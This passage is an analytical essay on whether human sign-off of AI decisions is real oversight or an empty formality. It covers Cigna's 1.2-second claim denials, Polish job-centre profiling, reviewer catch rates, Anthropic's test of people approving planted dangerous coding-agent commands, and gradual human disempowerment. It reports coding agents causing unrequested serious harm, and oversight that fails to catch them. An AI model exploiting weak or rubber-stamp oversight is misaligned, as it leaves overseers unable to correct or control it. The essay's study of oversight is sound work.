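These laws also aim to make a person answerable for the decision. The officer's approval puts a name on the file, but Khan cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls a worker in this position a "moral crumple zone" because the worker absorbs the blame when a system fails. The bank chose to give the officer six seconds per applicant, yet she may have to answer for errors that nobody could catch in that time. A California bill, AB 2575, would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. That seems fairer to nurses, but an injured patient would then have to hold the hospital or the developer responsible.

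Supporters of SB 947 also appealed to the "dignity of work" in a statement from Sen. McNerney's office. Verdier's objection to Uber also seems to be about dignity, since it would apply even if the computer were right. On this view, when a person's livelihood is at stake, another person should consider the case, and the officer who clicks once hasn't done so. A long conversation with an officer who had no power to change the result might make the applicant feel heard, but it couldn't correct a wrong decision.

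Sceptics can reply that a refusal from a prejudiced official is no more dignified than an accurate one from a machine. This is a strong argument if dignity means fair treatment, but weaker if it means a chance to be heard. The GDPR and the British Act both protect that chance by letting people respond to an automated decision. But an applicant who doesn't respond gets no hearing, and any mistake in his case will probably stand.

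## What human reviewers of AI decisions do in practice

Some real reviewers have worked faster than the hypothetical loan officer who spends six seconds on each applicant. Records from an insurer, a public employment service and software teams show how long reviewers took or how often they rejected a proposal. Counting the errors they stopped is harder because it requires knowing which proposals were wrong.

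### Inside a review queue

Suppose a system at a benefits office recommends granting or rejecting each claim. The claim appears on the reviewer's screen with a score, a few facts and the recommended decision already selected. One click accepts the recommendation and brings up the next claim. To overrule the recommendation, she has to open the full file, perhaps phone the claimant, enter a different decision and write a reason that her supervisor may read.

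Her workload limits how often she can refuse a proposal. Suppose she has seven hours a day for 200 claims, and needs a minute and a half to accept a proposal but 20 minutes to refuse one. She can refuse at most six a day, or 3 percent. If the system gets 5 percent of claims wrong, which is ten a day, she will approve at least four of them even if she recognises every error.

What a reviewer can change also matters. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies review arrangements using an idea from the theory of computation called an oracle machine, a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a person, and a question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different results.

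In trivial monitoring, the person has no real questions to answer and can only let the machine finish or stop it. In an endpoint action, the person answers one real question at the end, and that answer is the result. In an involved interaction, the person answers several along the way. A route planner, for example, could show a driver one route to accept or reject, offer a choice of several, or plan the trip with the driver step by step, starting with the departure time.

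The benefits reviewer has an endpoint action because she can enter a different decision. If she never has time to do so, she is in practice only monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues interpret the SCHUFA ruling this way. The bank took the last step, but the court treated the credit score as the decision.

They also sort failures of human review into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside pressures. Their main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept misclassifying them, and warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver was looking down, allegedly at a phone. Nobody could have reacted to the warning in time, though an attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian without it.

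### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In many American states, a doctor must review a health-insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how the insurer Cigna met this requirement. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checked each test or treatment against a list of the conditions for which Cigna would cover it. According to former employees, the company's doctors signed off denials of the mismatched claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

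At about 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take Cigna's doctors about 100 hours. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled, and one doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months.

The system saved money only because the review was so quick. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to deny them. In 2014 it estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, which is less than a proper review would have cost.

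Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5 percent to do so. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

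Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and disputed that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said that these reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna called the lawsuit baseless and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

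At the end of March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed. He found that the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts to support their claim for denied benefits, but he let them try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also agreed with Cigna that three of them lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives a trial date of 30 November 2027. A parallel case is under way in Connecticut, so the courts have not yet decided whether 1.2 seconds can count as a doctor's review.

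### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

From 2014, Polish job centres also used a scoring system that left the final decision to a person. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, software used 24 pieces of data to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About 30 percent were placed in the third profile, for people with serious difficulties such as illness or addiction, and job centres offered them little help.

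The government intended the software to advise clerks, who could override its result. Early statistics indicate that they did so in just under 1% of cases. Most clerks lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

This refusal rate may understate the clerks' influence, because they also entered the data. A clerk had to choose which of 22 set answers matched a person's own account of their main obstacle to finding work. AlgorithmWatch reports that decisions might in some cases be adjusted to what the unemployed person expected. A clerk could presumably do this by choosing a different answer, without refusing a result.

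Poland's audit office later found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In a government evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called it useless in their daily work, although clerks had accepted about 99 percent of its results. The Constitutional Court ruled against the scheme in 2018 because parliament should have decided which data the software could use. The government then decided to abolish it by December 2019.

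### Refusal rates and catch rates

A refusal rate of 1 percent would be right for a system that is wrong 1 percent of the time, so a low rate doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is rubber-stamping. A better measure of a reviewer is her catch rate, the share of the system's wrong proposals that she rejects or changes.

Suppose a system proposes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. Two reviewers each refuse 150 proposals. The first reads the files, and 140 of the proposals she refuses are wrong. The second refuses at random, so about 3 of the proposals she refuses will be wrong, since 2 percent of all the proposals are. The table assumes that refusing a wrong proposal corrects it and refusing a correct one creates an error.

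| | No reviewer | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Wrong proposals refused | 0 | 140 | 3 |
| Catch rate | 0% | 70% | 1.5% |
| Correct proposals refused | 0 | 10 | 147 |
| Errors after review | 200 | 70 | 344 |

An inspector who saw only the refusal rates could not tell the two reviewers apart, even though the random one leaves more errors than having no reviewer. In yes-or-no decisions like these, a reviewer reduces errors only if more than half of the proposals she refuses are wrong.

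A low refusal rate is much stronger evidence when there is an independent estimate of the system's error rate, because reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of proposals they refuse. The Polish clerks changed one result in a hundred, so they caught at most a tenth of the software's errors if it put one person in ten in the wrong profile, but they could have caught nearly all of them if it misplaced only one in a hundred.

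The time a reviewer spends is separate evidence. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so Cigna's doctors could not have caught errors that only the record would reveal, however few there were.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Software developers now approve AI proposals all day. In its manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks the user's permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Anthropic suspects that many users click through by reflex but concedes that most of the commands are probably safe, so the 3 percent refusal rate is as ambiguous as the Polish one.

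To measure how often human reviewers catch a dangerous command, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

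Anthropic published these figures to support its decision in August 2026 to make auto mode the default for many users. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still miss more than half. A more serious gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, because a useless classifier that blocked everything would also catch every dangerous command.

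Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

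Experienced users seem to supervise the agent less by approving each action and more by interrupting it. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's data, reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this share passes 40 percent after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent in about 9 percent of its work steps, compared with 5 percent for new users. They may be catching errors they would have missed while clicking through approval requests, but the usage data can't confirm this.

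People are also much more critical of some proposals than of others. Users reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, thirteen times the rate for single commands. Some users must have rejected a plan because they changed their minds, not because the agent made an error. Still, a plan describes the whole task in terms the user understands, while a single command may mean little by itself.

### Reviewing AI-written code

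Developers usually submit finished changes to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague can review before the changes go in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the company was close to that goal and was labelling about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

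The table shows what happened to review over the study period.

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month. Most of the extra work went into approvals without comment, which roughly doubled.

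Reviewers do not seem to have been more lenient towards AI-written code as such. He and colleagues compared pull requests made after the goal was set, allowing for the author, the month and the size of the change. Those labelled as AI-written received about 9 percent more human comments than the others and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to approval. There was too much code for the reviewers to read all of it closely.

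As human review declined, the share of the company's pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that counting reversals misses many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. One would also expect this result if human reviewers had never caught many errors, or if the automated reviewers caught the same ones.

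Studies of open-source software have found similar results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that as leading open-source AI projects produced more code, people wrote fewer review comments per line. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

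Comments are an imperfect sign of attention, since a reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong has little to write. The open-source studies therefore show a decline in visible review, but not how many errors got through.

### What might raise the catch rate

The most obvious remedy, giving reviewers fewer cases, may help but is unlikely to be enough. If the benefits office cut its reviewer's queue from 200 claims to 150, she would have time to refuse ten a day instead of six, which is enough for the seven or eight errors she could expect to see. The coding evidence partly supports this remedy, because testers caught fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated, and the company's reviewers handled extra volume mostly by approving without comment. But the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

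An organisation can also measure the catch rate directly by planting known errors in the queue, as Anthropic did. A few are enough to expose a reviewer who catches almost nothing. Someone who catches 70 percent of errors has about one chance in 400 of missing five in a row (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024), while a reviewer who refuses 1.5 percent of cases at random will miss all five 93 percent of the time. A precise estimate takes many more, since even with 100 planted errors the margin of error for the 70 percent reviewer is about nine percentage points either way.

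The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the reviewer may learn to recognise them and ignore the rest. The organisation must also make sure they can't do harm. Anthropic changed only the text that testers saw, so approving the dangerous command never ran it. Planting errors regularly might also keep reviewers alert, but Anthropic's experiment did not test this, since each tester saw only one planted command.

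Another proposal is to have the reviewer record her own decision before she sees the system's. She then can't simply defer to it, and any disagreement marks the case for a second look. However, she has to do the whole job herself, so the organisation loses most of the time it hoped to save. The organisation could instead use this method on a random sample. In the example of 10,000 decisions, a 5 percent sample would take 83 hours at ten minutes per file and contain about 10 of the 200 errors. That would help estimate how often the system is wrong but leave most of the errors in place.

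Chiodo and colleagues want systems to ask for a person's judgment at several points. They argue that this could have overcome the automation bias in the SCHUFA case. Their argument is theoretical, and they acknowledge that a long series of questions can tire the reviewer and hide superficial engagement.

The remaining remedy is to protect people who refuse. Cigna's scorecards and the Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors suggest that employers can discourage refusals without forbidding them, but neither example shows that protection would solve this problem.

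Making reviewers answerable for their decisions can make them more or less careful, depending on which decisions they have to justify. Bodkin and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable checked more and relied less on automation. The Polish clerks felt accountable too, but mainly for changing a result, so accepting it was the safe choice. An employer that wants careful review would have to ask reviewers to justify refusals as well as some approvals.

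Bodkin and colleagues propose something like this for companies that use AI to develop AI. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without AI help. The group as a whole would have to understand all the key aspects, though nobody would have to explain why a model behaves as it does if no one in the field knows. If the group failed, development of that work would stop until they could explain it. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its permission to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make staff study the work more closely, but they have not yet tested the scheme.

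### When the system is more accurate than the reviewer

These remedies would help only if the reviewer's judgment improved the decisions. Suppose the system is right 98 percent of the time and a reviewer working alone is right 95 percent of the time. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated and that she follows her own view whenever they disagree. Of the 200 wrong proposals in 10,000, she rejects 190, or 95 percent. But she also rejects 490 of the 9,800 correct ones. The final decisions contain 500 errors, compared with 200 if she had approved everything without looking.

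A reviewer can improve on the system if she refuses to sign off only when she has a specific reason to think it is wrong, such as a fact it did not have. The outside doctor who overturned van Terheyden's denial had read his medical record, which the PxDx list did not take into account. A reviewer who sees only the data the system used has less to add, though she may still notice an obvious mistake.

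In Anthropic's experiment, human review added almost nothing to the classifier's protection. The classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Requiring both to approve a command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone. That 0.6-point gain would have required a person to answer every request.

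A very accurate system also makes it harder to stay attentive. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer checks 50 a day, she sees an error about once every 20 working days. She may also lose the skill to recognise one. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the library and their ability to read and debug code, and it did not make them significantly faster on average.

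Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment does not show that they would do this well, but someone checking one important change is in a better position to judge it than a tester answering the fiftieth request of the session.

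## How far human sign-off resembles the religious devices

Several critics already describe human review of AI decisions as a formality. The bluntest account is *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an essay on Futurium, a European Commission forum. The essay describes a compliance officer who approves AI-generated transactions in milliseconds as "performing a ritual the regulation imagines as judgment". It also describes a radiologist who signs off a thousand AI readings in a shift, which would allow about 29 seconds for each over eight hours. The radiologist is legally liable for every reading but hasn't done the thinking that the signature stands for. According to the essay, everyone involved knows this, and "the fiction is preserved by aligned incentives", since admitting it would stop the deployment and the income from it.

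On that account, sign-off meets the definition of a legal fiction, because the people who use the description know that it fits the facts badly. But the essay's evidence is thin. It gives no source for the radiologist, and its main proof is that lawyers at the prominent firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed briefs citing cases that an AI system had invented. A failure at one firm can't show that nobody is able to review AI output. The Amsterdam appeal court also named the fiction when it found Uber's review little more than symbolic, which contradicts the essay's claim that nobody does.

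Others make the criticism more cautiously. *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to AI Harm* (Kak and Green, 2021) challenges the worldwide trend towards policies that require human oversight. A Verfassungsblog post (2025) discusses whether a person's mere presence makes anyone accountable or is "largely symbolic". Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of human sign-off with the heter iska or the murabaha, so the claimed likeness still needs testing.

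### The same four parts

The comparison with the religious devices applies to a loan officer who approves a model's 200 loan refusals with one click. Her bank reports 200 human decisions, although both she and the bank know that she hasn't considered any of the applicants. An officer who reads a loan file, phones the applicant and then agrees with the model has made a real decision, just as a merchant who buys a car, keeps it for a month and sells it on credit has made a real sale.

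The table sets her approval beside the two financial devices.

| Part | Heter iska | Murabaha | Human sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden result | A fixed return on a loan | Interest on a loan | A serious decision about a person by software alone |
| Permitted category | A share of an investment's profit | Profit on a sale | A human decision that software assists |
| Formal act | The parties sign the iska | The bank buys the goods and resells them | The reviewer approves the proposal |
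| Escape clause | The manager proves a loss or swears to the profit | The goods perish while the bank owns them | The reviewer refuses or changes the proposal |
| Who can set it off | The manager, who gains from it | Nobody; it takes an accident | The reviewer, whom the firm employs |
| Who approves the form | A rabbi or rabbinical court | The bank's sharia board | The firm, and a regulator or court if somebody complains |
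| Who bears the loss if the clause goes unused | The manager | The customer, who owes the full price | The applicant, while the reviewer may take the blame |

All four parts of a device have a counterpart in sign-off, but the person harmed by a decision can't use the escape clause. Fink, by contrast, had every reason to prove his trading losses and argued hard for the chance. In lending, only the officer can refuse the model's proposal, and a rejected applicant may not know that the officer exists. If refusing becomes impossible in practice, the applicant is unlikely to notice, and the officer may have no reason to complain. The problem could go undetected for years, whereas the first serious dispute over an iska reveals whether its clause is usable.

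Scrutiny also comes at a different stage. A sharia board, though paid by the bank, examines a contract before the bank uses it. A firm can design its own human review of AI decisions and face an independent examiner only after a complaint, as Uber did. But that examiner is a court or public authority, which the firm didn't choose.

Lawyers disagree about what makes a review real much as rabbis disagree about witnesses. *Brit Yehudah* accepts an iska if the manager still has even a remote chance of proving a loss. The test for Britain's intelligence services is about as easy to meet, since a person need only have had an opportunity to intervene. The Taz wanted witnesses who knew something about the manager's business, and Britain's data protection regulator similarly wants reviewers who understand the system's output.

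The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which oversees the EU's own institutions, asks for more than either rabbinic authority does. It defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. An iska remains valid if the manager never tries to prove a loss, but under the Supervisor's definition an officer who never evaluates the system's decisions provides no oversight, even if she could have refused every proposal.

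### How a power to refuse can lapse

The iska and sign-off are most alike in that each can have an escape clause that becomes unusable even though its wording stays the same. Rosensweig explains how electronic trading may have done this to the iska's clause, which still requires eyewitnesses to a loss. The manager is therefore worse off, even though banks now have far more evidence of losses because they keep scans of cheques and records of every trade. Rabbis who treat an iska as a sham when no loss can be proved must now ask whether an old and accepted contract has become one.

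Something similar can happen to a reviewer. Suppose a bank's rules let an officer reject any decision an AI model proposes, and she needs 12 minutes to check one properly. She can check 40 in an eight-hour day. If the model proposes 400 a day, she can check only a tenth of them, and at 4,000 only one in a hundred, although the rules still allow her to reject them all.

Lack of information can have the same effect. eDiscovery Today's *Human in the Loop Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a "dashboard illusion", in which the reviewer sees a tidy paragraph and an approve button, but not which sources the system ignored, what it assumed or what it did five steps earlier. The system may well have logged all this, but a log of several thousand steps is little use to a reviewer who has only 12 minutes.

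The officer's problem is easier to solve than Fink's. The rabbinical court refused to accept his records, and he couldn't have made electronic trades visible to witnesses at any price. The officer is allowed to read the log, and her bank could hire more reviewers, slow the system down or have it produce explanations with fewer steps. Her power to refuse therefore depends largely on what the bank is willing to pay for.

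Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that banks and other firms will keep paying for close human oversight. They argue that a firm with strict oversight will lose business to rivals that give AI systems more control, and that AI will eventually work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee closely. If they are right, people may lose their power over AI decisions at every firm, even though each firm could restore it by itself.

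The officer could ask a second AI system to read the log for her. Kulveit and colleagues expect human review to depend increasingly on such help. The Futurium essay objects that the checking system may use the same underlying model as the system it checks, and so miss the same errors. An officer who relies on the second system resembles a witness who sits beside the manager and reads the broker's figures off his screen.

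Even so, this kind of help can reduce errors. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. A bank that cares about accuracy may have good reason to use a second system. But if the officer refuses a proposal only when the second system tells her to, the refusal is her own decision to about the same extent as her approvals were.

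Human sign-off is less like the religious devices in how likely a different outcome must be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a loss may be enough to keep an iska an investment, and for many authorities that category decides the matter. But a review that catches one in a thousand wrong refusals does not help the other 999 applicants. Sign-off therefore loses most of its value long before it becomes impossible for the reviewer to reject the AI's decision.

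The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) proposes a much higher standard, telling company boards to ask whether the reviewer can "out-think the system when it matters", not merely whether one is present. Few people could meet this standard if it meant being more accurate than a very good model across thousands of cases. It is more realistic if it means recognising when the reviewer has information that the system lacks, such as the contents of a patient's medical record.

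### Obedience and results

A defender of murabaha can say that God permitted sales and forbade riba, so the customer obeys by buying, whatever the economic result. A click on an approve button seems hard to defend this way, because people want human review mainly for what it does, such as catching errors. If a review catches none, its defenders can't appeal to the value of obedience instead. A sign-off that achieves nothing therefore seems harder to justify than a sale made only to avoid riba.

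Some religious rules require both a human act and the person's attention, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Jewish Action discusses whether a computer could check a ritual slaughterer's knife, which must be perfectly smooth and very sharp. The *Shulchan Arukh* requires the slaughterer to check it twelve times "with mindful concentration". A laser may warn him that the blade is dull, but even a laser that never missed a nick couldn't replace his own check, so the rule isn't only about the state of the blade. A slaughterer who checked the knife without paying attention wouldn't meet the requirement either.

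This rule resembles the human oversight laws more closely than the ban on interest does, because it requires a person to do something rather than refrain from something. It also suggests that someone can value human judgment for its own sake without accepting an empty performance of it.

Human oversight laws have several aims besides accuracy. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a "panoply of roles" that regulators might expect a human in the loop to play, and warn against placing someone there carelessly. An officer who spends six seconds on each file gives nobody a hearing, but a court can still use her signature to identify whom to summon. A formalist could defend sign-off on this ground, but only if it is fair to hold the signatory responsible.

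### Claiming that nobody acted, or that somebody did

The Sabbath devices let their owner say that he did nothing on the day of rest, whereas sign-off lets a firm say that a person did something. According to *Can I Let My AI Agent Run on Shabbat*, an article on Chabad.org, many people rely on a lenient view that lets a merchant keep a website active over the Sabbath, as long as no human intervenes on the day itself. A lender in Europe that made loan decisions this way would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, because no human had intervened.

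Suppose an observant Jew owns a small lending firm and leaves an AI agent to decide applications from Friday evening until Saturday night. On Saturday morning, the agent refuses someone a loan. The owner wants to tell her rabbi that nobody acted and the regulator that a person made the decision, but she can't truthfully say both about the same refusal. If the agent paused for her approval, clicking to approve would break the Sabbath. She could satisfy both the rabbi and the regulator by having the agent hold its proposals until Saturday night, then reading the files before deciding.

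Her statement to the rabbi is the more accurate of the two, since nobody considered the application on Saturday morning. The religious arrangement describes the facts fairly well here, and the sign-off would misdescribe them. Some Sabbath devices involve less accurate claims. The user of a KosherSwitch moves the switch because he wants light, gets light within half a minute, and claims not to have lit the lamp. Both the switch and the batch approval depend on how much a person must contribute before an act counts as his. The switch's user does much to turn on the light but denies that the act is his, while the bank attributes a decision to an officer who contributed almost nothing to it.

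Rabbis may come to reject the claim that nobody acts when an AI agent works on the Sabbath. In a responsum for the Rabbinical Assembly, the association of Conservative rabbis, Barmash (2019) considers AI machines alongside the old practice of relying on non-Jews for help on the Sabbath. She wants guidelines for these machines that let people observe the day and benefit from its rest. A non-Jewish helper does act, so if an AI agent were more like a helper than a timer, its owner would need a different justification for using it.

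Appearances matter in both fields. Axios' *Can Jews run AI on Shabbat?* (2026) explains that an agent left running over the Sabbath might not break Jewish law but could appear to, which might be reason enough for an observant Jew to avoid it. Human sign-off carries the opposite risk, that a forbidden decision will appear permitted because it has a person's name on it.

### People who never agreed

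Spiro and Fink both signed their iska, and Spiro had emailed Fink the document beforehand, but a loan applicant signs nothing about the bank's reviewing officer. Fuller thought a fiction was dangerous only when somebody believed it. The bank and the officer don't believe that she considered each application, but the applicant may. If he does, the claim that an officer decided his case is a false statement to him rather than a fiction.

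Defenders of the comparison can answer that consent to the religious devices is often minimal too. A bank customer may be bound by a heter iska he has never read, posted on the bank's wall. But he asked for the money and knows roughly what he will pay, whereas a rejected applicant receives nothing and can also lose a right because a human signed off on the decision.

Human sign-off closely resembles a device that Hanafi jurists disputed, by which a landowner keeps his neighbour's right of pre-emption from arising. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an applicant's right to obtain human intervention and contest the result depends on the decision being solely automated. A bank can prevent that right from arising by adding an officer to the decision. On Abu Yusuf's reasoning, the applicant has lost nothing, because he never had the right. Al-Shaybani would answer that preventing a right from arising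 has the same effect as destroying it.

Abu Yusuf's view is more convincing if the officer really reviews the file, because the applicant then gets a human decision at the start and has less need to demand one later. If she clicks without reviewing it, the applicant gets neither a human decision nor the right to ask for one. The rabbinic approach that Stein Hain describes also counts against an empty review, because the rabbis generally didn't approve of a device that spared one person a burden at another's expense.

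### Who takes the blame

When an iska works as its drafters intended, the loss falls on the manager. When sign-off fails, the applicant suffers first, but the blame may fall on the reviewer. Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Here a person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. eDiscovery Today uses a cruder phrase for the same idea, "scapegoat in the loop".

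The batch-approving officer shows how large this burden can be. At 200 refusals a day for 220 working days, she signs 44,000 a year. If the model is wrong in 2 percent of them, her name is on 880 wrong decisions. Chiodo and colleagues argue that failures of human review are often outside the reviewer's control. They want the law to recognise that some arrangements work better than others and to assign responsibility accordingly, without "scapegoating" the reviewer.

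Fink had to repay money lost in the market, but he chose the trades, agreed to the witness clause and could have stopped trading when prices fell. That makes him less of a scapegoat than the officer, who chose neither the model nor the number of files. If responsibility should fall on whoever controls the risk, most of it belongs to the bank in the officer's case.

Naming a reviewer can still do some good. Someone who expects to answer for her signature has a reason to refuse to sign files she hasn't read, or to report that she has too many. This works only if she can refuse or report without losing her job, and if her refusal stops the decision. Otherwise her employer can find someone less scrupulous to sign, and the applicant is no better off.

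### Whether an empty form is worth keeping

Suppose the reviewers at a benefits office have stopped refusing anything because the software proposes far more decisions than they can read. The law still requires their approval. Parliament could repeal the requirement and admit that the software decides, or keep it in the hope that the reviewers will one day have time to use their power to refuse again.

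The best reason to keep the sign-off requirement is that restoring a legal power is harder than using one that already exists. If the office doubled its staff, the reviewers could begin refusing claims the next day. After a repeal, Parliament would first have to pass a new law, perhaps against opposition from everyone who had saved money in the meantime.

Kulveit and colleagues offer a broader reason to value such positions. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to run them. Voters and consumers exert open pressure, but officials also use discretion when they apply the law, and soldiers can refuse orders. As AI systems replace this labour, institutions may come to serve human interests less, even if no system tries to seize power. They compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and tend to be less responsive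 to their citizens. On this reasoning, a clerk who can lawfully refuse keeps an institution slightly dependent on people.

The paper's suggestions include laws that mandate human oversight of critical decisions, but it describes these laws as likely to be mostly stopgaps. The more such a law costs firms, the more they gain by getting around it, and they may hand authority to AI systems "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". Countries that enforce such laws strictly may also fall behind those that don't.

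Cost may explain which forms survive. The 20-minute batch approval costs a bank almost nothing, so the bank has little reason to lobby against the law that requires it. Reviewing every file carefully would mean paying several more officers. As with the double sale in Rubin's account of riba, a cheap workaround can protect a rule's wording by removing the reason to attack it. An empty review requirement might therefore outlast a demanding one, and its survival would not show whether it helps anybody.

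The objection to an empty formality is that it hides how much control people have lost. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which democratic processes "might persist formally but become less meaningful". Politicians still vote, but they rely on AI systems to advise on which laws to pass, draft them and interpret existing law. Oversight boards remain but struggle to control the systems that carry out policy. To detect such a change early, the paper proposes measurements such as the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, but a company that had a person sign every decision could report that share as zero.

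An unused power to refuse may also decay. A Jewish lender who has relied on the heter iska for thirty years could lend without interest tomorrow, since this takes only money and willingness, but a clerk who has spent as long approving claims without reviewing them may no longer know how to judge one. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will replace, even before it does. The World Economic Forum article likewise says that organisations often spend heavily on models and too little on the people meant to govern them. A prohibition on interest is therefore easier to revive than a practice of review, so the long survival of the religious bans gives only weak support to keeping an empty sign-off.

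In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) rejects the picture of people drifting passively into disempowerment. He argues that Kulveit and his co-authors leave out feedback that would slow the problem down and describe only feedback that makes it worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters bargained over AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that many workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also expects results to differ between the EU, the United States and China because their institutions are very different.

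Jedlička's objection makes a smooth and universal loss of control less likely, though he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. The objection also depends on people noticing what has changed. Weavers could see the power loom, but a rejected applicant who receives a letter from a named officer doesn't see the AI behind the decision. Jedlička remarks that when companies lay off staff, the actual cause matters less than who or what the public blames. By the same reasoning, an empty sign-off could direct anger at clerks and weaken the resistance he predicts.

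Jedlička's account of lock-in is another argument against keeping an empty form in reserve. He describes how sunk costs and organisational routines make early choices hard to reverse, as happened with railway gauges. If the benefits office dismisses its experienced investigators and rebuilds its work around 4,000 automated decisions a day, the reviewers will keep their legal power, but using it could bring the office to a halt.

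The drivers' case against Uber in Amsterdam suggests the opposite. Uber said its staff had reviewed the deactivations, and the drivers could challenge this because the law treated a deactivation differently if no person had really been involved. If the law had treated both kinds alike, showing that the review was symbolic would have gained the drivers much less. A requirement that firms often evade can therefore still be useful, as long as someone outside the firm can examine what the reviewers did. It stops being useful once courts accept a single click as a human decision, because an applicant then has nothing left to challenge.

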